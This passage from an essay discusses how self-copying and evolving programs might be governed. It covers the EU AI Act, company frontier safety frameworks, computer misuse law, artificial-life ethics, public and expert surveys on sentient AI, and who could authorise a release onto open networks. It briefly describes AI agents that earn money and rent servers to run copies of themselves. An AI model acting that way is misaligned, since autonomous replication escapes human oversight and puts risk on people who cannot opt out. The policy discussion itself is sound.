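The European Union has gone beyond requests. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the preamble mentions models that copy themselves as a possible risk of this kind. The requirement covers large companies but not hobbyists with small programs.

AI companies also set rules for themselves. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, included a warning level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 put autonomous replication in a group of risks for further study, without the thresholds that trigger safeguards for its main risks. Companies can rewrite these frameworks whenever they like, and the frameworks address what a model can do, which is only one factor in whether a population of programs will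 evolve.

Computer misuse law has more force. Robert Tappan Morris was the first person convicted by a jury under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them. A researcher who releases an organism that breaks into other people's machines therefore could not use curiosity as a defense.

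However, the offence is breaking into a computer, and copying or evolving is legal in itself. Network Tierra ran with its hosts' consent, and an agent that earns money and rents its own servers doesn't need to break into anyone else's. The law also works by punishing people, which becomes harder as an organism's descendants grow less like anything its author wrote. Punishment also comes too late to recall those descendants.

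Ethical rules have developed slowly in the field of artificial life. Mark Bedau and colleagues called for ethical principles in a list of open problems in 2000, as *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?* (2009) recounts. They expected the field to change how people understand life and death, much as the theory of evolution had. Ordinary research ethics offers little help because it protects human participants, animals and personal data. Yin, for example, states that the search for self-copying patterns needed no ethics approval because it was computational. That was reasonable for patterns on a grid, but an experimenter could truthfully give the same reason for breeding digital organisms with something like a nervous system. The American policy on dangerous biology also does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves foreign countries or institutions that the government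 considers a threat.

### What surveys have asked

No large survey seems to have asked people whether anyone should create programs that evolve. The closest ones ask about sentient AI.

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, reports AIMS results from 3,500 US adults surveyed in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 69 per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than people. One in five thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI.

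A person can support both a ban and rights, wanting nobody to create such beings but wanting them treated well if somebody does. The result suggests that Metzinger's proposed moratorium on artificial consciousness would be more popular than most philosophers might guess. But survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given, and they give up nothing by supporting a ban. The answers also date from 2023, when far fewer people used AI.

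Researchers are less certain that sentient AI should be off limits. In 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 US adults when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. They published the results in 2025 as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*.

| Median estimate of the chance | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
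| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Both groups were divided over whether people should create such systems, though majorities in both wanted developers to put safeguards in place now. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad put similar questions to 67 specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Their median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that a computer with subjective experience would exist by 2030, and 50 per cent by 2050. The specialists had chosen to answer a long survey on digital minds, so they may take the possibility more seriously than their colleagues.

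None of these answers transfers directly to digital organisms. A ban on sentient AI would cover a sentient chatbot that never reproduces but not a digital worm that evolves and feels nothing. Respondents who pictured a suffering robot might be content for biologists to run Avida. The forecasts can't support the inevitability argument either, because people estimated when sentient AI would arrive under the policies they foresaw, and a ban would change those policies.

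### Who could decide

Bostrom and colleagues' simplest proposal is a vote among everyone who could take the step. They recognise that this would favour going ahead, because people who thought the step a bad idea may never have learned how to take it. Adamala, for example, stopped working towards mirror cells. If someone else later learned to build them, a vote restricted to capable laboratories would include that person but not Adamala.

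Giving a vote to everyone the step would affect removes this bias, but an organism on the open internet would affect nearly everyone. Ethan Signer, the biologist who taught Mertz at MIT, had asked of genetic engineering "who decides how and to whom gene manipulation is to be applied". The participants at Asilomar discussed laboratory hazards and mostly set aside the military, commercial and social uses that had worried Signer and Mertz. *Taking responsibility*, an essay on the meeting's legacy, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' independence for a time but eventually led to distrust. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises a related criticism by Shobita Parthasarathy, that the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to consider what people around the world fear from new technologies.

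Who should decide can depend on the case. For a sealed experiment with simple programs, a researcher and their institution can reasonably decide, since nobody else is exposed. If the organisms might be sentient, someone should represent their interests, as ethics committees do for laboratory animals. Within its limits, Network Tierra needed permission only from its volunteers.

A release onto open networks is different because people could not opt out individually. A company has no authority to accept that risk for its competitors' customers, nor does a government for other countries. WHO points out that mirror bacteria could do disproportionate harm in low- and middle-income countries and wants those countries to take part in the decision. The same argument applies to countries where hospitals and power companies run old computers that nobody updates.

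An international agreement would have the best claim to represent humanity, although governments represent some of their own citizens badly and future generations not at all. If the agreement required every government to consent to a release, one cautious government could block something good for a long time. Wrongly blocking a release is easier to accept than wrongly allowing one, because governments could later reverse a refusal but might be unable to undo a release.
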